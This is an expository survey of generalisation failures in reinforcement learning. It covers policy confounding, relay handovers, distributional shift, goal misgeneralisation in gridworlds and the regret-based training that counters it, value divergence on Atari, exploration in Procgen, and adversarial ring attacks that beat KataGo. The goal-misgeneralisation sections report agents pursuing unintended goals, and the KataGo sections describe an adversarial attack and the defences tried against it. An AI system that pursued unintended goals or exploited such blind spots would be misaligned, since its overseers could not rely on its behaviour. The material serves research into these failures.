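The advantage makes no difference if the agent can calculate the average update exactly. Take an agent that has the key and is beside the door, where it moves right with probability 0.9. Moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0.95. In a standard policy network, each move right changes the preference for "right" by 0.1 times the chosen measure, and each move left changes it by −0.9 times that measure. The average change using Q is

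0.9 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.0045

Using the advantages, which are 0.006 and −0.044, the average is

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.044 = 0.0045

The two are equal because only the difference between the actions matters, and subtracting V from both leaves that difference unchanged.

Real agents learn from small batches. If a batch includes eight visits to this state, there is a 43% chance that the agent moved right every time. In that case, the average change is 0.1 with Q, more than 20 times the exact figure, but only 0.0006 with the advantage. The inflated Q update makes the agent more likely to move right, so later batches contain fewer other moves.

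Larger batches should therefore reduce the harm from using Q. They did so in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

Most PPO implementations normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This can cancel the benefit of using advantages. If a batch contained only the two moves above in their usual proportions, normalising would turn 0.006 into 0.33, so routine successes would have a large effect again. In Key2Door, PPO agents with normalised advantages failed the test. Suau suggests that normalisation explains why PPO did so badly in the 2023 experiments, even though it used advantages. If so, those results are weaker evidence about on-policy learning in general than they first seemed.

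The formula assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from actual returns. If a network learned Q from the same incomplete features, the formula would no longer hold as stated. Suau points out that the three gridworlds were designed to expose policy confounding, and draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

### Taking over from another agent

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested agents on simulated robots that have to move without falling over. One trained agent controlled the robot for a while, then a separately trained agent took over and had to keep going for 500 steps. The researchers took the handover states from the first agent's most successful runs, so a hopeless starting position could not explain a fall.

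The experiment used 160 trained agents, ten for each combination of four robots and four algorithms. The table gives the average failure rates when both agents had trained with the same algorithm. SAC and TD3 are off-policy.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 60.5% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 36.9% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 19.8% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.5% |

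When the original agents kept control, they failed less than 4% of the time on average. Ant was much easier than the other robots, probably because it has four legs and rarely falls. The fourth algorithm, a form of PPO trained to withstand small disturbances to its observations, also had high failure rates on every robot except Ant.

Different agents held the robot's upper body in different postures. After a handover, the new agent had to shift the robot into its own posture without losing balance, and most failures came within the first 100 steps.

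The value estimates partly predicted failure. For SAC on Humanoid, the average estimate was 590 in the agent's own states, 305 in handover states where it went on to succeed, and 103 in those where it went on to fail. But when the agents succeeded, they earned about as much as the agents they had replaced, so the estimate of 305 was probably far too low. A low estimate can indicate that a state is unfamiliar even when the agent will succeed there.

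Lan and colleagues used these estimates in a remedy called Self-Trajectory Augmentation. About 90% of training episodes start from a state that the agent reached earlier, and these episodes last only 100 steps. To choose that state, the method draws five stored states from which the agent once did well and picks the one with the lowest current value estimate.

| Robot, taking over from another SAC agent | Ordinary SAC | Practice from 16 other agents' states | Self-Trajectory Augmentation |
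|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

The method didn't reduce returns in ordinary tests. On Humanoid, choosing stored states at random lowered the failure rate only to 19.7%, so picking states with low value estimates helped. Practising from the states of just one other agent raised the Humanoid failure rate to 55.7%, perhaps because the agent in training overfitted to the other agent's movements.

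A larger replay buffer helped much less than in the gridworlds. When Lan and colleagues kept all three million training steps in SAC's buffer instead of the latest million, its failure rate fell from 38% to 34% on Humanoid but rose from 27% to 41% on Walker2d. A likely reason is that old data from the Frozen T-Maze include the detours that the test requires, while a robot's old data may not include any postures like another agent's.

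For the same reason, relay failures are weaker evidence of policy confounding. Suau and colleagues count them as a simple form of it, but an agent may also fall because it has never learned what to do in the posture it starts from. Showing confounding would require evidence that the network does not use information it needs, such as the result of the test that switched the signal's colour.

More recently, *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reported similar behaviour in drone racing, where policies trained on a single track in effect memorise one trajectory. One policy crashed after the researchers added a gate along the path it already flew. Another turned right on a new track because the first turn on its training track had been to the right, and it crashed.

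### Detours and new starts among other kinds of change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify changes by source and timing. The source can be the starting state, the effects of actions, the observations, the rewards, or the way a device carries out the policy. The change can occur between training and testing, during learning, or both. They treat a difference in which states the agent visits as an effect of such a change or of ordinary learning, not as a source.

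Key2Door and the relay tests change the starting state, while the ice changes the effects of actions. Under the taxonomy, a new maze layout is also a change of starting state, because the layout is fixed when the episode begins. This category therefore includes tests in both reachable and unreachable states, although good performance in every reachable state guarantees success only on the tests in reachable states.

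Wibowo and colleagues tried one change of each type in a 30 by 30 gridworld. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C (another on-policy method) for 400 episodes, making the change after episode 250 and letting the agents continue learning. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

| Period | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| After moving the start from the bottom edge to the right edge | 55% | 72% | 59% |
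| After the obstacles begin to move | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| After shifting the agent's view by one cell | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| After changing the size of the rewards | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| After rounding the network's outputs | 87% | 82% | 81% |

No algorithm handled every change best. Moving obstacles hurt PPO most, while the shifted view hurt DQN most. Five runs are too few to settle close comparisons, and PPO was still improving before the change, which may hide part of its drop in performance.

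These averages also mix the initial failure with later relearning, but DQN's first episode shows the initial effect separately. The researchers measured success as a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single failure can lower it by at most 0.02. With the new start, DQN's average fell by exactly 0.02 after one episode, which means it failed its first attempt in all five runs. DQN had passed the new-start test in Key2Door but failed here, so learning from a replay buffer does not reliably prepare an agent for a new starting point.

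## Gridworld tests of which goal an agent has learned

An agent that fails in an unfamiliar state may get stuck or wander, or it may head efficiently for the wrong place, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Such an agent keeps its skills in new states but pursues an unintended goal, because that goal and the intended one required nearly the same behaviour in its training states. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In one, PPO agents learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the corner.

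The designers of that maze built in the ambiguity. The agent cannot move the cheese, so no amount of exploration, with or without a bonus, would have shown it a maze with the cheese somewhere else. To resolve this kind of ambiguity, the designer has to change the training levels. An agent can also create an ambiguity through its own habits, as in policy confounding, and more exploration can resolve it.

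### Monster Gridworld

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent in Monster Gridworld, a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. An apple gives a reward of 1, and a collision with a monster gives −1. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. Picking up a shield earns no reward, so the best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

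The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes can do well in them whether it always prefers shields or prefers them only while monsters remain. In the longer test episodes, the agents often destroyed every monster, which put the 25-step agent in states it had rarely visited in training. It kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than the 200-step agent.

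The 100-step agent behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The problem disappears somewhere between 25 and 100 steps, but the experiment tested only three training lengths, so it doesn't show the exact point.

The 25-step agent still ate some apples, so shields were not its only goal. Its training data also contained evidence about the intended goal, because it received rewards for apples and never for shields. But a correct value function would assign shields a high value while monsters are around and no value afterwards. An agent with almost no data from monster-free states has to extrapolate from states where shields are useful.

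### Tree Gridworld

In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, the agent changes the states it trains on as it becomes more skilful. The grid has 10 by 10 cells and up to ten trees, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. New trees appear more slowly when few are left. The values in the table come from the formula and settings in the paper.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
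|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29% | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 22% | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 9% | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 million steps |

The best policy is to chop sparingly when trees are scarce. The agent learned while acting in 256 copies of the grid that never reset. At first it moved at random, rarely chopped trees and usually had ten around it. Chopping faster brought more reward, so the agent got better at it, and it kept chopping when only one to three trees were left. Most of the copies lost all their trees, and the reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to chop vigorously only when at least seven trees were standing. With the minimum growth rate set to zero, the trees died out for good.

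Shah and colleagues interpret the early agent's goal as closer to "chop as fast as possible" than to "chop sustainably". Its behaviour also fits an agent whose goal is to maximise long-run reward but which has not yet learned how slowly trees grow back. An experimenter who sees the agent chop down the last tree cannot tell from this whether it has the wrong goal or wrongly predicts regrowth.

### Regret in a corridor

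An agent in the five-cell corridor can learn the wrong goal and still have a near-optimal average return. Suppose the reward is in cell 5 in 99% of levels and in cell 1 in the rest, and the agent can see which cell holds the reward. The agent starts in cell 3 with γ = 0.9, so the best policy gets a return of 0.9 in every level. A policy that always goes right gets 0.9 in the common levels and 0 in the rare ones, an average of 0.891. If training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best, it may stop with this policy.

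Regret is the shortfall in a particular level:

regret = best possible return in the level − the policy's return in that level

The policy that always goes right has a regret of 0 in the common levels and 0.9 in the rare ones. If the experimenter trains the policy on the levels with the highest regret, they will use only the rare ones, where going right earns nothing.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of both points. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may fall short of its optimum by up to ε. If levels that separate the two goals make up a share of ε or less, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still be within ε of the best average return. If training instead minimises the largest regret in any level to within ε, the policy will be within ε of the best return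 on every mixture of those levels. This is because an agent that sees the whole maze could have zero regret in every level, so the trained policy's largest regret is at most ε, and its average regret can't be higher than that. The proof assumes that the separating levels are available for training and that the reward is correct in them.

### Random levels against high-regret levels

The same researchers trained PPO agents in three 13-by-13 gridworlds. They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The last column gives the approximate share at which agents trained on randomly drawn levels began to pursue the intended goal.

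| Gridworld | Intended goal | Competing goal | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

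The researchers compared random training with two methods that favour high-regret levels. Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. ACCEL also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating level. Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two. The practical estimate was the highest return the agent had ever had in a level minus its current average return there. The exact estimate used the solution of the maze.

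Both methods usually made separating levels much more common in training. In Cheese in the Corner, they produced the intended behaviour when the share of separating levels was 1%, where random training failed. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three gridworlds at every share above zero, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

Longer random training did not fully replace the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising when random training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of random training reduced misgeneralisation less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

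### Where the regret-based methods failed

The worst failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random training. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one every time, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is about 2. Chests are scarce in the separating levels, so the agent seldom opens them all by luck. Its regret is then underestimated, and ACCEL discards these levels even though they are the ones most needed for training.

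Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a regret estimate that identifies difficult levels more reliably. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by p(1 − p) instead of regret, where p is the agent's success rate. This score could miss goal misgeneralisation because it is zero whenever the agent always fails, whether the level is impossible or the agent is heading for the wrong corner.

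A method that only replays levels cannot find levels that distinguish the goals if the levels it draws from include none. ACCEL, which also edits levels, succeeded even when none of the original levels did so, once its edits could put the cheese anywhere, but a designer has to think of allowing such edits. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested 122 cheese positions in a single maze, some agents succeeded at most positions but failed at a few.

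The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level, because it may have to guess, which makes some regret unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training can get stuck on levels where regret cannot fall further, even if the agent could still improve on other levels.

Choosing levels with low returns instead of high regret fails badly. In Cheese in the Corner, this method filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which the agent could not reach the cheese, because such mazes have the lowest possible return even though they have no regret.

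### Which goal wins when training allows several

To make the dish easier to notice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated its position six times in the agent's input. When they included the position only once, even random training was fairly robust at small shares of separating levels. The thresholds in the table therefore depend on how the input represents the maze as well as on the training levels.

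Agents can also differ in which features they learn most readily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that 108 maze agents trained on coloured crosses, rings and other shapes tended to follow shape over colour. Most of these agents had trained on one object and then on another, and they often still valued features of the first object after training on the second. An experimenter who knows only the final training levels may therefore guess the wrong goal. Each agent had a single random seed, so the general pattern is more reliable than the result for any one agent.

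### What these tests add to value error

An agent can choose wrongly even when its value error is small. Suppose the corridor agent ignores the reward's position and values every level as if the reward were in cell 5. When the reward is in cell 1, its estimates for cells 2, 3 and 4 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but the correct values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The average error is only 0.13, and the estimate for the starting cell is right, yet the agent walks away from the reward and earns nothing. Averaged over all training levels, the error would be about 0.001. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch in learned reward models, which can have a low error on their data and still produce a policy with large regret.

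An experimenter also cannot tell from value error where the agent will go, only how wrong its estimates are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore scored their agents on the competing goal too, although no agent had trained on it.

| Return in ordinary levels | Intended goal, separating levels | Competing goal, separating levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Any | The agent generalised as intended |
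| High | Low | High | Goal misgeneralisation |
| High | Low | Low | The agent lost its skills |

Even a complete map of an agent's values may not show which goal the agent acts on. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents in CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game, on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the end. The value network gave the highest values to states beside that wall, with or without a coin. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though this meant leaving the states with the highest values.

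### Why the tests do not show an internal goal

Shah and colleagues define a goal by the agent's behaviour alone, and state that the agent need not represent it. For example, an agent that goes up or left wherever possible would often reach the top left corner without representing the corner.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that solves a MiniGrid task with a small decision tree, which can be read directly. Each test in the tree checks for an object in one nearby square. The tree is enough for the training maze but does not capture the task of reaching the goal, and the agent gets stuck when the goal or the lava moves. The work calls this goal misgeneralisation, although getting stuck looks more like a loss of skill.

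Langosco and colleagues tried to make the behavioural test more exact. In a small gridworld, they compared how probable a path was for an agent seeking some goal and for a policy with no goal. Paths to the goal's old position scored 0.9999 for goal-seeking, and paths where the agent got stuck scored 0.07. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system, and raises similar doubts about looking for goals inside a network.

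Internal evidence can still rule out some explanations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a language model moving through a gridworld picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. They could also decode the rough positions of the model and its goal from the model's internal activity, but this alone does not prove that the model uses that information.

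Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, changed the activity in an agent's network to test whether the agent used it to decide where to go. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese agents, which was trained in mazes with the cheese anywhere in a 5 by 5 region at the top right. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese, and changing a single number in one of these channels often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. The agent therefore represented the cheese's position, although it sometimes ignored the cheese. When it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it went to the cheese in 71% of mazes, and more often when the cheese was close, so the goal it had learned is poorly described as reaching the corner.

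## Evidence from larger environments and strong game-playing systems

Researchers can compute the correct values and list the states an agent has missed in a gridworld, but not in Go, simulated robotics or most video games. Experiments in these larger environments use less direct evidence, such as impossibly large value estimates, scores on new levels, and losses to weak opponents. By these measures, some gridworld findings also hold in larger environments, while others depend heavily on the task.

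### Impossible values on Atari

DQN has all three elements of the deadly triad, but Fu and colleagues rarely saw values diverge on small problems. To find out how often divergence happens in larger ones, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no correct value can be further from zero than

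1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

Any estimate beyond this limit must be wrong. The researchers called such cases "soft divergence".

"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" tested 336 combinations of settings three times on each game, for about 57,000 runs in total. Value estimates often passed 100, and many quickly grew to over a million. But no run diverged without bound, and the estimates usually fell back below 100 as training continued.

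The recovery is surprising because the estimates in the endless X and Y problem never recover. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the recovery in a similar two-state problem by adding an adjustable number, u, to the approximator. The estimates w and 2w then become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). At first u is 0, so with γ = 0.9 the target for X is 1.8 times its estimate, and w grows. The same updates also raise u, which brings the ratio of the two estimates closer to 1. Once u is above 8, the target for X is lower than its estimate, and updates at both states move the values back towards zero. A neural network has many more adjustable numbers, which may be why its values can recover too.

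The algorithm strongly affected how often impossible values appeared. Q-learning that bootstraps from the same network it is training produced them in 61% of runs. Double Q-learning was much more stable. It chooses the next action with the network in training but takes that action's value from a lagging copy, which also reduces overestimation.

| Change | Runs with impossible values, Q-learning | Runs with impossible values, double Q-learning |
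|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | Fell from 94% to 21% | Fell |
| Largest network instead of smallest | Rose from 53% to 67% | Stayed at about 10% |
| Strongest prioritised replay instead of none | Rose from 52% to 77% | Rose from 2% to 23% |

The replay result is the most direct evidence about the training distribution. Prioritised replay changes how often the agent trains on each stored transition. Partly correcting for this change made impossible values somewhat less common, so the change probably caused some of the instability.

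The researchers had expected larger networks to diverge less because they would behave more like a table, in which divergence can't happen. The results contradicted this hypothesis, but larger networks still got the best scores, as they did in Fu and colleagues' gridworlds.

Runs with impossible value estimates generally scored worse, but some Q-learning agents played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, apparently because they still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. This fits the gridworld evidence that an agent can act well with inaccurate values if it ranks the actions correctly.

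The test misses many errors, since an estimate of 90 counts as possible even if the correct value is 5. The runs were also too short for the agents to reach their best scores, so the percentages mostly describe early training. Theorists still treat the danger as real. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, cites it as a reason to prefer on-policy learning, but notes that on-policy training can also diverge.

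### Exploring with an ensemble in Procgen

Video game screens seldom repeat exactly, so Jiang and colleagues replaced the visit counts of their 5 by 5 grid with disagreement among five value estimates, in a method called exploration via distributional ensemble (EDE). Each estimate predicts 200 quantiles, which describe the range of returns that might follow an action. The agent's uncertainty about an action is σ, where

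σ²(s, a) = average over quantiles j of [ variance over estimates i of θᵢⱼ(s, a) ]

and θᵢⱼ is the value that estimate i gives for quantile j. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + φσ(s, a), where φ sets the strength of the bonus.

Suppose there are two estimates, each with two quantiles. If both estimates predict quantiles of 0 and 10, σ is 0. The outcome is uncertain, but the estimates agree about how uncertain it is, so the agent would learn little from another visit. If one estimate predicts 2 and 2 while the other predicts 8 and 8, σ is 3, and the agent has a reason to try the action.

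The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters in Procgen because similar screens can have different values in different levels. A bonus that included both led to much lower test scores than one based on disagreement alone.

The researchers trained EDE on 200 levels of each of Procgen's 16 games for 25 million steps, with five seeds, and tested it on the full range of levels. Its median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the same kind of agent with ordinary ε-greedy exploration. EDE also uses temporally equalised exploration, with 64 copies of the agent in these experiments. Scores fell when the researchers gave every copy the same bonus strength, and fell further when they kept the variation between copies but replaced the uncertainty bonus with random actions. Directing exploration towards uncertainty therefore mattered more than varying it between copies.

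Other exploration methods gave mixed results. Two ensemble methods that work well on Atari did worse than plain DQN in Procgen, probably because their bonuses did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Repeating the same random action for several steps helped only slightly.

EDE's success also varied greatly between games. PPO, in the last column, is the usual baseline.

| Game | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels | PPO, new levels |
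|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 27.5 | 22.1 | 3.7 |
| StarPilot | 46.9 | 49.6 | 24.9 |
| Dodgeball | 15.9 | 13.3 | 1.6 |
| Chaser | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Miner | 1.1 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| Maze | 5.7 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Heist | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In Chaser and Miner, EDE barely learned the training levels, so its low test scores are weak evidence about generalisation. In Heist, it learned the training levels fairly well but failed on new ones. Jiang and colleagues think Chaser, Miner, Maze and Heist all require planning far ahead, which is hard for agents that act directly on Q-values. QR-DQN also did badly in these games.

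EDE may do well on new levels partly because it learns faster. In BigFish, it scored three times as much as PPO on the training levels too. When the researchers compared seven other algorithms, those with better training scores also tended to have better test scores in many of the games. Faster learning could not explain the results of the four-rooms experiment with five exploration schedules, because the training returns were equal.

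### Crafter and changes other than exploration

Jiang and colleagues also tested EDE in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, while PPO scored 4.6% and Rainbow, the DQN variant EDE is built on, scored 4.3%. A specialised network with about a hundred times as many parameters scored 12.1%.

The comparison with Rainbow does not isolate the effect of exploration. Although the main text describes exploration as the only change, an appendix also lists a different way of predicting the range of returns, batches twice as large, and the removal of prioritised replay. Strong prioritisation lowered scores on Atari, so removing it may account for some of the improvement. Crafter also has no separate test worlds, so the result shows faster learning across many worlds but does not directly measure success in new ones after training.

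### Varied starting states in a 3D maze and on robots

Explore-Go, which begins each training episode with an exploring phase and discards the data from that phase, improved returns on new layouts in four rooms. Weltevrede and colleagues then tested it in ViZDoom, where the agent has a first-person view and must find a green vest in a labyrinth. The vest was in one of four places during training and one of 14 during testing. The agent needed a memory because it could see only part of the labyrinth at a time. The researchers cleared this memory at the end of each exploring phase, so the agent continued as if the episode had just begun.

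Over 20 seeds, agents trained with and without Explore-Go had similar training returns, but the Explore-Go agents did significantly better in the test. Varied starting states can therefore help an agent that doesn't see its whole environment. However, the labyrinth's walls stayed the same throughout, so the agents only had to cope with new vest positions.

Results were weaker on Finger Turn and Reacher, two simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In both tasks, the robot has to move part of its body to a target.

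| Input | Training contexts | Seeds | Effect of Explore-Go on test returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical description of the robot and target | 5 | 30 | Slight gain, possibly due to chance |
| Images | 30 | 10 | Clear gain in Finger Turn only |

The experiments don't establish whether Explore-Go helps more with images, because the image experiments also had more training contexts and used a different algorithm. The gains may have been small because random actions are enough to explore these tasks. If so, an ordinary agent may already visit varied states, and the exploring phase would add less.

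The researchers did not have exact values for the labyrinth or the robots, so these results are stronger evidence that Explore-Go works than that accurate values explain its success.

### Exploring after training

An agent can also explore when it meets a new level, instead of trying to prepare for everything in advance. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) developed such a method, ExpGen, in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*. It relies on their finding that exploring behaviour carries over to new levels better than reward-seeking behaviour.

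They trained agents to ignore the score and spread their visits over as much of each level as possible. At every step, an agent received

r = log ‖ s − s_k ‖

where s is the current screen and s_k is its k-th most similar screen from earlier in the episode. The less familiar the screen, the higher the reward. They compared these agents with others that sought the game's own reward in the same 200 training levels.

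| Game | Drop on new levels, exploring agent | Drop on new levels, reward-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

A reward-seeking agent can do well in training by memorising what to do in each level. In another experiment, the researchers hid the walls and the goal from an agent with a memory and trained it on 128 mazes. The agent could work out which maze it was in only by bumping into things, yet it solved 85% of the training mazes. In new mazes it did about as well as an agent moving at random. Memorising is harder for an exploring agent, perhaps because its behaviour contains no information about where the rewards were.

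ExpGen combines one exploring agent with ten reward-seeking ones. If enough of the ten choose the same action in a new level, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise, the exploring agent takes over for a random number of steps, which may bring the game to a state where the ten agree again. Randomizing the number of steps prevents the two kinds of agent from moving back and forth between the same two states forever.

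With PPO as the base algorithm, ExpGen raised the score on new levels from 5.6 to 8.3 in Maze and from 2.4 to 7.4 in Heist, two of the games in which EDE failed. EDE did better in Dodgeball, scoring 13.3 to ExpGen's 2.9. Exploring during the test may be much riskier in Dodgeball, where a single hit can end the game, than in a maze, where a wrong turn usually only wastes time. But the methods also use different base algorithms, so this comparison can't show whether it is better to explore during training or during the test.

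Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge the danger in tasks where one wrong action could be disastrous. They suggest adding estimates of each action's advantage, so that the agent can rule out actions the estimates agree are bad. This would not help if the estimates wrongly agreed that a bad action was good. ExpGen would not help either if its agents agreed on a bad action, because it explores only when they disagree.

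### How a weak player beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead.

The researchers trained another program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to a position but had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

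The adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary plays so badly in general that human amateurs can beat it.

The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at over 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late.

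Humans can use the same trick. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, the expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the trick to beat several Go programs. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained on, but even these rates are notable for such a weak player.

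### How later defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the ring attack under way as starting points for 0.08% of its training games. After this training, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. In one, KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary. The table combines results from both studies.

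| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move by KataGo | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
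| May 2024, more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched deeply. They usually worked well against the attacks that KataGo had trained on, but a new adversary could beat the version that had gone through nine rounds after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. To a human, the various rings look much alike and are equally easy to defend against.

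To test whether KataGo's convolutional network made it vulnerable to ring attacks, Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program that used a vision transformer instead. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks.

### Does KataGo fail because it rarely visits these positions?

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it can miss the corrective feedback that an ordinary task provides. KataGo can overestimate the safety of a ring and still get good results, because its opponent makes the same error and doesn't attack the ring. Positions in which the ring is about to be captured would then rarely appear in its training games.

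Several results fit this account. The weakness appears in programs with different networks and against an opponent that plays unlike KataGo. Adding a small number of ring positions was enough to stop a particular attack. Bootstrapping is also an unlikely cause, since KataGo trains its estimate of the chance of winning on actual game results.

But win rates do not measure how rare the dangerous positions are in self-play. A direct test would be to count them in KataGo's training games and check whether KataGo's errors are largest in the rarest kinds of position. The test would also need to compare rare positions with common ones of similar difficulty, because a rare position may also be hard to judge.

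The later defences suggest that rarity is not the whole explanation. Even after training on many rings, KataGo still misjudged slightly different ones, so its network had apparently not learned the general idea of a ring. Its earlier training may be partly responsible, because in the nine-round defence the researchers continued training an existing network, which may have left it with legacy features like those Igl and colleagues studied. Training a new network on varied positions from the beginning would test this.

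These positions can all arise from legal moves, so they are reachable states. The relay tests on simulated robots also use reachable states, but a Go adversary searches for the ones in which its opponent is weakest.

### What gridworlds leave out

The exact measurements in four rooms depend on conditions that larger environments rarely meet. When an agent sees the whole map, each state has one correct value. In Procgen, two levels can look the same at a given moment, apart from irrelevant details such as the background, but have different values because of what is off the screen. Jiang and colleagues point out that a network can then predict both values correctly only by using those details to identify the level. Lower value error on the training levels could therefore come with worse performance on new levels, which is the opposite of the pattern in four rooms.

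An agent that sees only part of its surroundings also has to act on its history, and there are far more histories than states. One layout of the reduced four-rooms grid has 160 states, but 20 steps with three actions allow about 3.5 billion sequences of moves. An agent may have visited every cell many times and still face a history unlike any in its training data. Weltevrede and colleagues expect that training on more varied histories would help, and their ViZDoom result is encouraging, but their formal argument covers only agents with a full view.

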